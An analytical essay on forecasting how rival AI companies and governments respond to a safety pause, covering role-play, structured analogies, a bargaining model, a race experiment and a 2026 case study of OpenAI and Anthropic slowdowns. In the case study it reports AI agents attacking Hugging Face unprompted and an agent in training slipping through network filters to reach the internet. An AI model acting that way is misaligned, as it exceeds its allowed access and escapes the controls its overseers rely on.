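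This weakens the case for asking one employee of A to write as B's chief executive. The Marine lieutenants who wrote as the guerrilla leader did think of moves they had missed before, so the exercise is still useful for listing possible moves. But an analyst shouldn't give much weight to the move the employee picks.

A likely reason is that one person can't easily follow how several parties will affect each other. A union negotiator who means to compromise may become less flexible after an insulting offer, and in a role-play somebody actually makes the offer. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends players who somewhat resemble the people they represent, but there is little evidence that casting matters. In the steel case, Green gave eight groups a "natural leader" as chairman and people good with numbers in the financial roles. Five of the eight were right, as were five of nine groups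 with randomly assigned roles. Company A could therefore probably fill most of B's team with people who have no connection to B.

Experts predict decisions better when they reason systematically from past cases. In *structured analogies*, each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar they are, and matches each one's outcome to one of a set of possible answers. An administrator then uses a fixed rule to derive the forecast, so the expert can't drop an analogy that supports an unwelcome answer. In Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), 46 percent of forecasts made this way were right, compared with 32 percent for experts who used no method. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), had reported 45 percent for analogies.

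Accuracy varied widely around this average. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 percent of the time, about as often as the role-players. For A's delay, comparable experts would be people who worked at a company when a competitor held back a product for safety reasons. They might be easier to find in the drug or aircraft industry than at AI companies.

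The method can still go wrong when someone chooses which cases count as similar. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm movement. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". If A's staff collected only stories of companies that lost their market after a delay, a fixed rule applied to those stories would forecast that B will exploit the delay.

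Analysts can also break the opponent's decision into parts, as adversarial risk analysis does. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) ask experts about the parts and recombine the answers with a statistical model of how people choose. They tried this in behavioural experiments with people instead of simulated opponents.

### A model that claims 90 percent

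The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims far higher accuracy for his computer model of political bargaining. Its users first ask specialists which parties have a stake in a decision, what each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. The model then estimates who would win each contest between two parties and simulates how the parties would shift their positions under pressure.

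The 90 percent figure comes largely from the US Central Intelligence Agency, which compared the model's forecasts with its own analysts' before the events took place. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the model was right 90 percent of the time. According to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, he has used it well over a thousand times and says that whenever its forecast differed from the experts', the model's was right.

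Outsiders can't easily check this. The CIA has declassified some of the questions but not the dates it asked them. A score of 90 percent also means little unless readers know how hard the questions were. If governments leave a policy unchanged in 85 cases out of 100, a forecaster who always predicts no change will score 85 percent. Feder's statement about disagreements would be stronger evidence because it leaves out the easy cases, but readers would need a list of those disagreements to verify it.

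The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, has criticised Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting record for resting on government and business work. Bueno de Mesquita replied that hundreds of his forecasts, all made before the outcome, appear in peer-reviewed publications, and that his model has beaten other models as well as experts. One outside evaluation, mentioned in *The New Nostradamus*, covered 21 policy decisions in the European Community, the kind of decisions that known parties negotiate. A critic asks on the web page *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita* whether the model can also foresee rare upheavals like those that swept the Middle East and North Africa.

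A good forecasting record wouldn't show that the simulated bargaining made the forecasts accurate, because specialists supply most of the information. Suppose a legislature is deciding how long a compulsory pause in AI training should last. Company A wants six months, a ministry wants three and Company B wants none. Multiplying each party's influence by how much it cares gives weights of 18 for A, 20 for the ministry and 24 for B. The weighted average is (6 × 18 + 3 × 20 + 0 × 24) / 62, or about 2.7 months. Anyone can calculate this on paper, so the simulation is worth using only if its forecasts are more accurate than an average made from the same inputs.

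Bueno de Mesquita told Publishers Weekly, in *Politics Is Predictable* (2009), that the model applies only where people have to coordinate with or coerce each other, not to markets. Company A could use it to predict a vote on a pause law, but not how many customers will leave during the delay, because each customer decides alone.

### Rivals who don't look ahead

A forecast can also fail because the opponent doesn't look ahead. David Montgomery, Marian Moore and Joel Urbany found in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (2005) that the managers they studied seldom did. A 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners, cited by Green, suggests that companies that do try to anticipate competitors rarely use a formal method. In the survey, 85 percent said their organisations relied on expert opinion to forecast competitors' actions, 8 percent said game theory and 7 percent said role-playing.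 The respondents were members of an international forecasting institute, so they were presumably more interested in such methods than most executives.

If B's executives don't look ahead either, they are close to level 0 in level-k reasoning, and A would learn more from studying B's budget cycle than from calculating an equilibrium.

Role-playing can also exaggerate how much attention B would give A's delay. Players who have just read a page about a conflict with A will spend the next hour thinking about A, while B's real board might discuss the delay for ten minutes between a lawsuit and a funding round. Green's conflicts don't reveal this problem, because the parties to a strike or a takeover can hardly ignore each other. Company A could test for it by putting its announcement in the middle of a brief about B's other troubles and seeing whether the players respond to it.

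### Volunteers in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave in a race whose rules they know. Online volunteers played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose to move one step forward safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but the players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

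Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. A player who made them half the time faced half that risk.

The payoffs explain much of the temptation to play unsafe. In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach 60 percent, two players who always play safe each get 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one player makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step. The risk of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, or about 7 percent, so the expected payoff is about 103. The other player gets 8.6. But if the other player replies with one unsafe move, they tie again, and each can expect about 56.

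Before collecting the main data, the two researchers registered their hypotheses that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who liked risk in a separate gambling task would make unsafe moves more often. The data supported neither hypothesis, and unsafe moves were common even at 90 percent. This is less surprising given that a single unsafe move against a safe rival is still worth about 99 points at that level.

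The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. Players who began with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later.

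Being behind mattered less consistently. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. When a player had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates instead linked being ahead with slightly more unsafe play.

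Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that fear of falling behind drives unsafe choices. The payoffs are a simpler explanation, because a player who is half a step behind near the end gains about 47 points by catching up. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. The researchers also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the rival's last move may not have caused the reply. They looked for these patterns after their registered hypotheses had failed, so somebody needs to test the patterns on new participants.

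They also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, and it reproduced the general pattern across the three risk levels. Since they chose two of the model's settings to fit the results from only three levels, the match adds little support.

Experiments in which volunteers play this game for small sums can show that a race can lead ordinary people to make unsafe choices, even if none of them is especially fond of risk. But they can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory will cut its safety tests, because volunteers have no shareholders, safety staff or regulators, and a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an escaped AI would hurt everyone. Experiments can also compare rules. For example, researchers could let half the pairs, chosen at random, see each other's moves immediately and make the rest wait three rounds. Any reliable difference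 in unsafe play would then be due to the delay, which AI companies are unlikely to let outsiders vary.

### Which method for which question

Company A has several questions about its delay, and the methods have been tested on different ones.

| What A wants to know | Method with the best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **How a negotiation with B will end** | Several groups acting out the roles | Eight or nine conflicts, mostly tested by one team |
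| **How B will answer a familiar kind of move** | Structured analogies from experts who lived through similar cases | Few AI companies have paused |
| **What a legislature will agree on** | A bargaining model with specialists' estimates | Outsiders can't check much of the record |
| **Whether a rule changes behaviour in a race** | A randomised experiment | Volunteers differ from company boards |
| **Which facts would reverse A's decision** | A game model | Nobody has tested its forecasts of a rival's reply to a pause |

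A forecast that is right 62 percent of the time can still change a decision. In the earlier estimate, B had only a 26 percent chance of matching the delay, so the delay was worth −0.20. Suppose A now runs a role-play that picks B's true reply 62 percent of the time and each of the two wrong replies 19 percent of the time. If the players match the delay, the probability that B will really match it rises to 0.26 × 0.62 / (0.26 × 0.62 + 0.74 × 0.19), or about 53 percent, and the delay is worth about 3.6.

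If the players ignore or exploit the delay, A keeps to its schedule and gets 0. The players would match the delay about 30 percent of the time, so the role-play is worth about 1.1 to A on average, before subtracting its cost, compared with 1.8 for knowing B's type for certain. A forecaster who chose among three replies and was right only a third of the time would not change A's probabilities.

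## Whether AI companies behave as the models assume

Two leading AI developers slowed parts of their work in 2026, so analysts can compare the models with a real case. The models assume that each company sees its rivals' moves, responds to them, has stable goals and makes decisions as a single unit. Each assumption is only partly true, and the first fails most clearly.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the November essays

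In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have cyberattack abilities that the company's own safety rules class as "critical". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many other jobs also waited while engineers moved them to safer systems.

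By early September, employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause that rival labs would join. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every company, then coordination among developers in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators.

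Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". On 14 September, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping.

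On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

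On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November to January at the earliest. He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work may go ahead. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

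Both companies kept selling new models throughout. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists Anthropic's release dates.

| | Words | Commitments | Slowing the company reports | Releases in the same months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Two essays calling for a slower pace | Embedded evaluators, the 14-day rule | Pretraining delayed at least six weeks, some general releases on hold | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
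| **OpenAI** | Altman's support for pacing, the November essay | Embedded evaluators | Two training pauses, GPT-6.1 Astra held back | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| **Google** | Hassabis's support for pacing | None in his reply | None in his reply | Four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November) |

Even with the reported slowing, progress may be faster than it was in 2025. The evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double the previous year's pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make 92 weeks of progress at the old pace in the remaining 46. Anthropic didn't stop all work, since its smaller research projects continued.

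### What rivals could see

A rival can match a pause only if it hears about it in time. IANS reported OpenAI's September pause on the 27th, four days before it ended. OpenAI described its August slowdown in the past tense ("we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling"), so competitors may have learned of the two-week pause only after it ended.

Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The delay made headlines 35 days later, on 30 November. A competitor that read the prospectus would have known about the six-week delay before it began, while one that relied on the news would have learned of it when much of that time had probably passed.

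Neither competitor could verify that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, because outsiders never saw the original November date and may not see when pretraining starts. In the comments on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another answered that employees would expose such a public deception. The prospectus is better evidence than either guess, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule, but readers still have only the company's word for how much.

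Unreleased models are even harder to see. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. The company announced Mythos in April, so rivals had no announcement to respond to for about two months.

Outside evaluators have made it a little easier to see what AI companies are doing. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings a week later, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was also measuring how fast Anthropic was progressing, whereas a rival deciding whether to pause needs to know whether a particular run is idle today. Anthropic also has not said that anyone will check whether it follows its 14-day rule.

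Altman complained that developers understand too little of one another's practices, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI has offered to regularly publish a measure of its models' ability, based on how well they predict the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, UA.News reported. A rival could therefore follow OpenAI's progress over time but couldn't easily compare that progress with its own.

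In 2026, rivals often took about as long to notice a pause as the pause lasted. A company that wants rivals to match a two-week pause therefore has to announce it beforehand, which it can't do when the pause follows an accident.

### Steady aims and changing beliefs

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would support a pause only if every competitor paused too. Both later backed a slower pace, so their aims may not have changed, but their condition was never met. Hassabis could have been sincere even though Google released four models in the autumn, because his competitors hadn't stopped.

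Amodei's position moved further. Anthropic spent 2025 supporting transparency laws for developers. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on aircraft regulation. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, and in November he delayed a training run without waiting for anyone. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

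The shift looks more like a change of belief than a change of aims. In September Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show researchers what could go wrong, but that current models do show them, so each month of delay now improves safety more. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, he had raised his estimates of both the hazard and the value of the time gained by delay. He also objects to pausing partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, which couldn't happen in the hypothetical case from Davos, where everyone stops.

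RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, showed how the same aims could lead a company to call for a general slowdown but refuse to stop alone. If Anthropic believes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. If we also assume, for illustration, a 90 percent chance if everybody slows down, and *p* is the chance that the others join, slowing gives 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which is more than 80 only when *p* is above two-thirds. This result depends heavily on Anthropic's trust in itself, since a company that thought its rivals just as careful would lose nothing by stopping alone.

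Even a payoff table based on Amodei's statements in January would have been wrong by September. Forecasters would be safer making payoffs conditional on events, for example by specifying what a company would do after an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Staff, shareholders and departments

Neither company acted as a single decision-maker. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They appealed to the government and not only to their managers, which suggests that many doubted a single company could act. Employees also disagree about where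 AI should lead. According to Lotz, some at Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei rejects.

Job applicants also have some influence. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If so, a pause could attract engineers, whereas Company B's recruiters in the earlier example were counting on A's engineers being bored. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what applicants value.

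Shareholders also influence these decisions. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. In its prospectus, the company listed the pretraining delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a higher standard of safety. Both descriptions can be true, but an analyst who read only one would misjudge how much the company thought it was giving up.

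Treating each company as a single player also obscures the fact that a company can slow some of its work while the rest continues. Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others following, while its product teams released Fable 5.2. Anthropic came close to delaying and speeding up at once, because it put off a large training run while releasing models it had already trained.

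It is uncertain how much the staff changed the decisions. The resignations and warnings came shortly before Altman's talk of a joint pause, and Amodei published the day after Siddiqui's report, but timing alone can't show that one caused the other.

### Whether anyone was responding to a rival

The clearest response, and also the least demanding, came when Anthropic promised embedded evaluators and Altman quickly promised them too. On the bigger question of pace, Altman had raised a joint pause with his staff before Amodei's essay appeared, and he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. His support therefore can't count as a best response to the essay, and both men may have been reacting to the same events.

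Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's two pauses and could look like an attempt to match them, but Amodei explained it differently. He had written in September that every frontier company should act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. By that account, Anthropic was responding to the danger that OpenAI's accident revealed, and would have had the same reason to slow down if OpenAI had not paused. A disclosure can therefore change a rival's behaviour more than a pause can, because the rival learns something about its own models.

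Some AI companies' safety policies cover how the company may respond to competitors' conduct. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. Under a similar footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

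Both clauses loosen safeguards in response to a careless rival. Tech Trenches describes an Anthropic pledge that worked the other way, under which the company would slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is too strong, but a promise to tighten safeguards does require every rival to behave well, while one careless rival is enough to loosen them. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of behaving well, all four will do so only 66 percent of the time. The rules therefore drift towards those of the least careful company even when each rival is fairly reliable.

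The slowdowns of 2026 didn't follow that pattern. In September, Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said that the older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and that the industry now needed rules for training them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for one such rule, under which developers would have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe.

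### What the companies may agree on

Competition law discourages AI developers from agreeing to slow down together, which would be the most direct response to a rival's pause. Governments generally forbid competitors to agree to limit production, and two developers who promised each other a slower pace might be accused of doing that. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start reassuring the public.

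The two were partly talking about different things. Altman's examples were independent auditors and safety cases, which any company can adopt alone. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, which are closer to an agreement on output. Like Altman, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislation was pending, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, and he thought embedded evaluators would make this easier. The dispute is therefore narrower than it sounds, but whether companies can legally make the hardest promise, "we will stop if you stop", remains an open question.

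Without an exemption, developers can still adopt safety measures publicly, one at a time, and hope that others follow. As in any leader-follower game, this works only if the followers can see what the leader does, and in 2026 they mostly had to rely on the leader's own account.

### Those who kept going

Google joined the calls for a slowdown, but it isn't clear that it slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists four Gemini 4 releases, the last of which Google ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the same development that Amodei gave as a reason to slow down. The releases don't prove that Google kept training its next model at full speed, just as Anthropic's releases didn't prove that its delay was false. The day after OpenAI announced the August pause, PYMNTS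 ran an article headlined *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

The leaders who publicly backed Amodei in September all ran American companies or their subsidiaries. Chinese developers had little reason to join them, because Amodei wanted to restrict their access to advanced chips and stop them from *distilling* American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). A company in Beijing would see this as a plan to slow it down much more than its rivals. By Amodei's estimate, American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. RogerDearnaley suspected that the leaders could accept such a delay because distillation had become harder and Chinese companies were falling behind.

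Developers that publish their models' weights pose a separate difficulty, wherever they are. Under Musk's version of pacing, research continues but companies keep the results from the public, so these developers would have to stop publishing weights. They also can't take back weights they have already published, so a rule they join late would cover only their later models.

### Fear, pressure or advantage

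The companies may have slowed down because their leaders were frightened by the same thing. The burdens OpenAI accepted support this explanation. Its monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slowed releases. Continued sales of existing models are only weak evidence against this explanation, because a company may fear its next model and think its present one safe. A stronger objection is that both companies were fixing security weaknesses they would have wanted to fix anyway. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trained its sensitive models on isolated computers, which protects the public from stolen weights but also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

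Public pressure as an explanation fits the timing of events in September well, when resignations, warnings, Altman's staff meeting and Amodei's essay came close together. It fits August less well because OpenAI had already paused by then, although the Hugging Face attack was public. It also does not explain why Anthropic first disclosed its delay in a prospectus's risk factors, where few members of the public would look.

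Critics prefer a commercial explanation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an equal slowdown would preserve the leader's position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that incumbents would write the rules for frontier developers and keep out newcomers. OpenAI also had a practical reason to accept a slowdown. Siddiqui reported that it was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a company that short of capacity gives up less by leaving a training run idle.

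Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November essay, but this doesn't support the critics' case, because the rise can't be attributed to the essay. A major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Tech Trenches, which is critical of Anthropic, makes this point itself. Its longer list of warnings that coincided with product launches and fundraising is suggestive, but Anthropic launches something most months, so any warning would fall near a launch.

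Commercial advantage explains the timing and wording of the announcements better than it explains OpenAI's pauses, which set back its own research. Fear is a more likely reason for the pauses than for both companies' release of stronger models within weeks. Mowshowitz's criticism allows for both motives. He argues that Anthropic tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but that doing so also draws them into a faster race.

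### What each method would have predicted

The following predictions are reconstructions, made with the outcome already known, so a good fit earns a method little credit.

| Method | Prediction | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Nobody slows down alone | OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work alone |
| **Assurance game** | Others match a visible pause | Others matched the words and the evaluators |
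| **Racing models with a high hazard** | The leader slows and those behind race | Fits if Anthropic and OpenAI lead and Google trails |
| **The Intelligence Rising wargame** | Companies lobby governments and deploy anyway | Companies lobbied, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| **Level 0** | Each company follows its own schedule and accidents | OpenAI paused after its own accidents, and releases continued |

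The level-0 prediction ignores rivals altogether, yet it explains both of OpenAI's pauses. The evidence against the prisoner's dilemma is also weaker than the table suggests, because a company may benefit from a two-week stop to close a security hole even if every competitor races. The wargame is not clearly wrong either, because its players refused to delay radically transformative AI on the last turn of a race, and nobody has yet faced that decision in reality.

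Adversarial risk analysis shows how much an observer should learn from a rival's words and delays, though it gives no single prediction. Company A's earlier estimate included three types of rival: commercial (50 percent), conditional cooperator (30 percent) and never stops (20 percent). If these types would endorse a call for pacing with probabilities of 80, 95 and 50 percent respectively, an endorsement raises the chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator only from 30 to 36 percent. If they would delay a large training run by six weeks with probabilities of 10, 50 and 0 percent, a delay raises that chance from 30 to 75 percent. But a commercial company might want the delay for its own security. If its probability of delaying is therefore 30 percent instead of 10, a delay raises the chance of a conditional cooperator only to 50 percent.

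Anthropic's delay is the best test so far because, by Amodei's account, no accident forced it, and its competitors now know about it. If OpenAI or Google postpones a comparable run before Anthropic restarts, without an accident of its own, that would support the assurance game. If one of them brings a run forward to use the gap, that would support the prisoner's dilemma. If neither changes anything, they may be following their own schedules, or they may have found a six-week delay too short to respond to.

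## How governments respond to companies' safety measures

If Company A delays its training run, Company B can respond only by competing, while a government can order either company to stop, fine it, award or cancel its contracts, or protect it from competitors or lawsuits. The government can also change the game between the companies, for instance by fining any company that races.

A government is also harder than a company to treat as a single player. A president may reject a slowdown while legislators draft a bill to require one, a court can overrule the president, and an election can replace the legislators before they finish the bill.

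### One player, many routines, or a bargain

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Graham Allison compared three ways of explaining that choice.

Most analysts use the *rational-actor* model, which treats the government as one person with consistent aims. On this account, President Kennedy's advisers weighed six options during the Cuban missile crisis, from doing nothing to invading. An air strike might have missed some missiles and would have killed Russians, while diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missile sites. A blockade showed resolve and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

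In the *organisational* model, a government is a loose collection of large agencies, each with its own procedures. Allison compares such a government to an American football team, whose quarterback can only call plays the team already knows. In the *bargaining* model, officials with different aims and unequal power bargain with each other, and the result may be one that none of them intended.

Allison illustrates the difference with a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves. The observer would at first assume that one player was trying to win. But if moving a rook led to the loss of a knight on the same side and left that rook as the main guardian of the "palace", the observer might suspect that several players were bargaining over the pieces.

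| Model | What an analyst looks for | What it might predict about A's delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational actor** | The government's aims, and what the delay does to them | Support, if the government fears an accident more than losing its lead |
| **Organisational** | Each agency's legal powers, procedures and past responses | Nothing new, unless an existing procedure applies |
| **Bargaining** | Who can decide or block, and what each of them wants | A compromise that depends on who has the president's ear |

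All three are flexible enough to explain almost anything after the fact. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the missile crisis did not explain the crisis. The expected responses in the cases below are again reconstructions.

### Limits on military use

In early 2026 Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from the US defence department's use of its model, Claude. According to Anthropic, the department would only deal with companies that accepted "any lawful use". The department threatened to label Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, which the company said the government had never done to an American firm.

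A rational buyer that objected to the exceptions themselves would have refused them from any supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out the threat against Anthropic, announcing the label on 27 February (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). But within hours the department agreed to what Tom's Hardware (2026) called "functionally identical conditions" from OpenAI. "Identical" may be too strong, because OpenAI and the department had apparently not yet signed a formal contract, and OpenAI thought its terms were stricter than Anthropic's. On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added explicit language against domestic surveillance (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026).

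An analyst using the bargaining model would focus on the quarrel between Anthropic and the officials. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, took a similar view in August. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

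On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

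MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI took the Pentagon contract, but also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic. A rival's options therefore include taking a competitor's customer while defending that competitor.

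### The call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei's September essay asked governments as well as companies to help slow AI development. A rational-actor analyst who took President Donald Trump at his word would have expected him to refuse, because Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins," and a slowdown would reduce the United States' lead over China.

His first response fitted that prediction. On 14 September he called the companies' fears "a hoax" in a live phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that protect established companies from newcomers. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes Sacks telling companies to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down. Vice President JD Vance was milder, telling Americans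 not to be afraid of AI but acknowledging its risks, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

Fifteen days after the "hoax" call, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. It recommends internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. Earlier that day he had promised to "never stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

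The Trump administration made a concession by backing outside auditors. Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland connects the change to the approaching elections and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails.

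The accord looks like a bargain in which companies that wanted auditors got the president's endorsement and officials who opposed new rules avoided them. The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. A rational-actor analyst could explain the shift by adding "win the elections" to Trump's aims, but this would count as a prediction only if the analyst had added it before 29 September.

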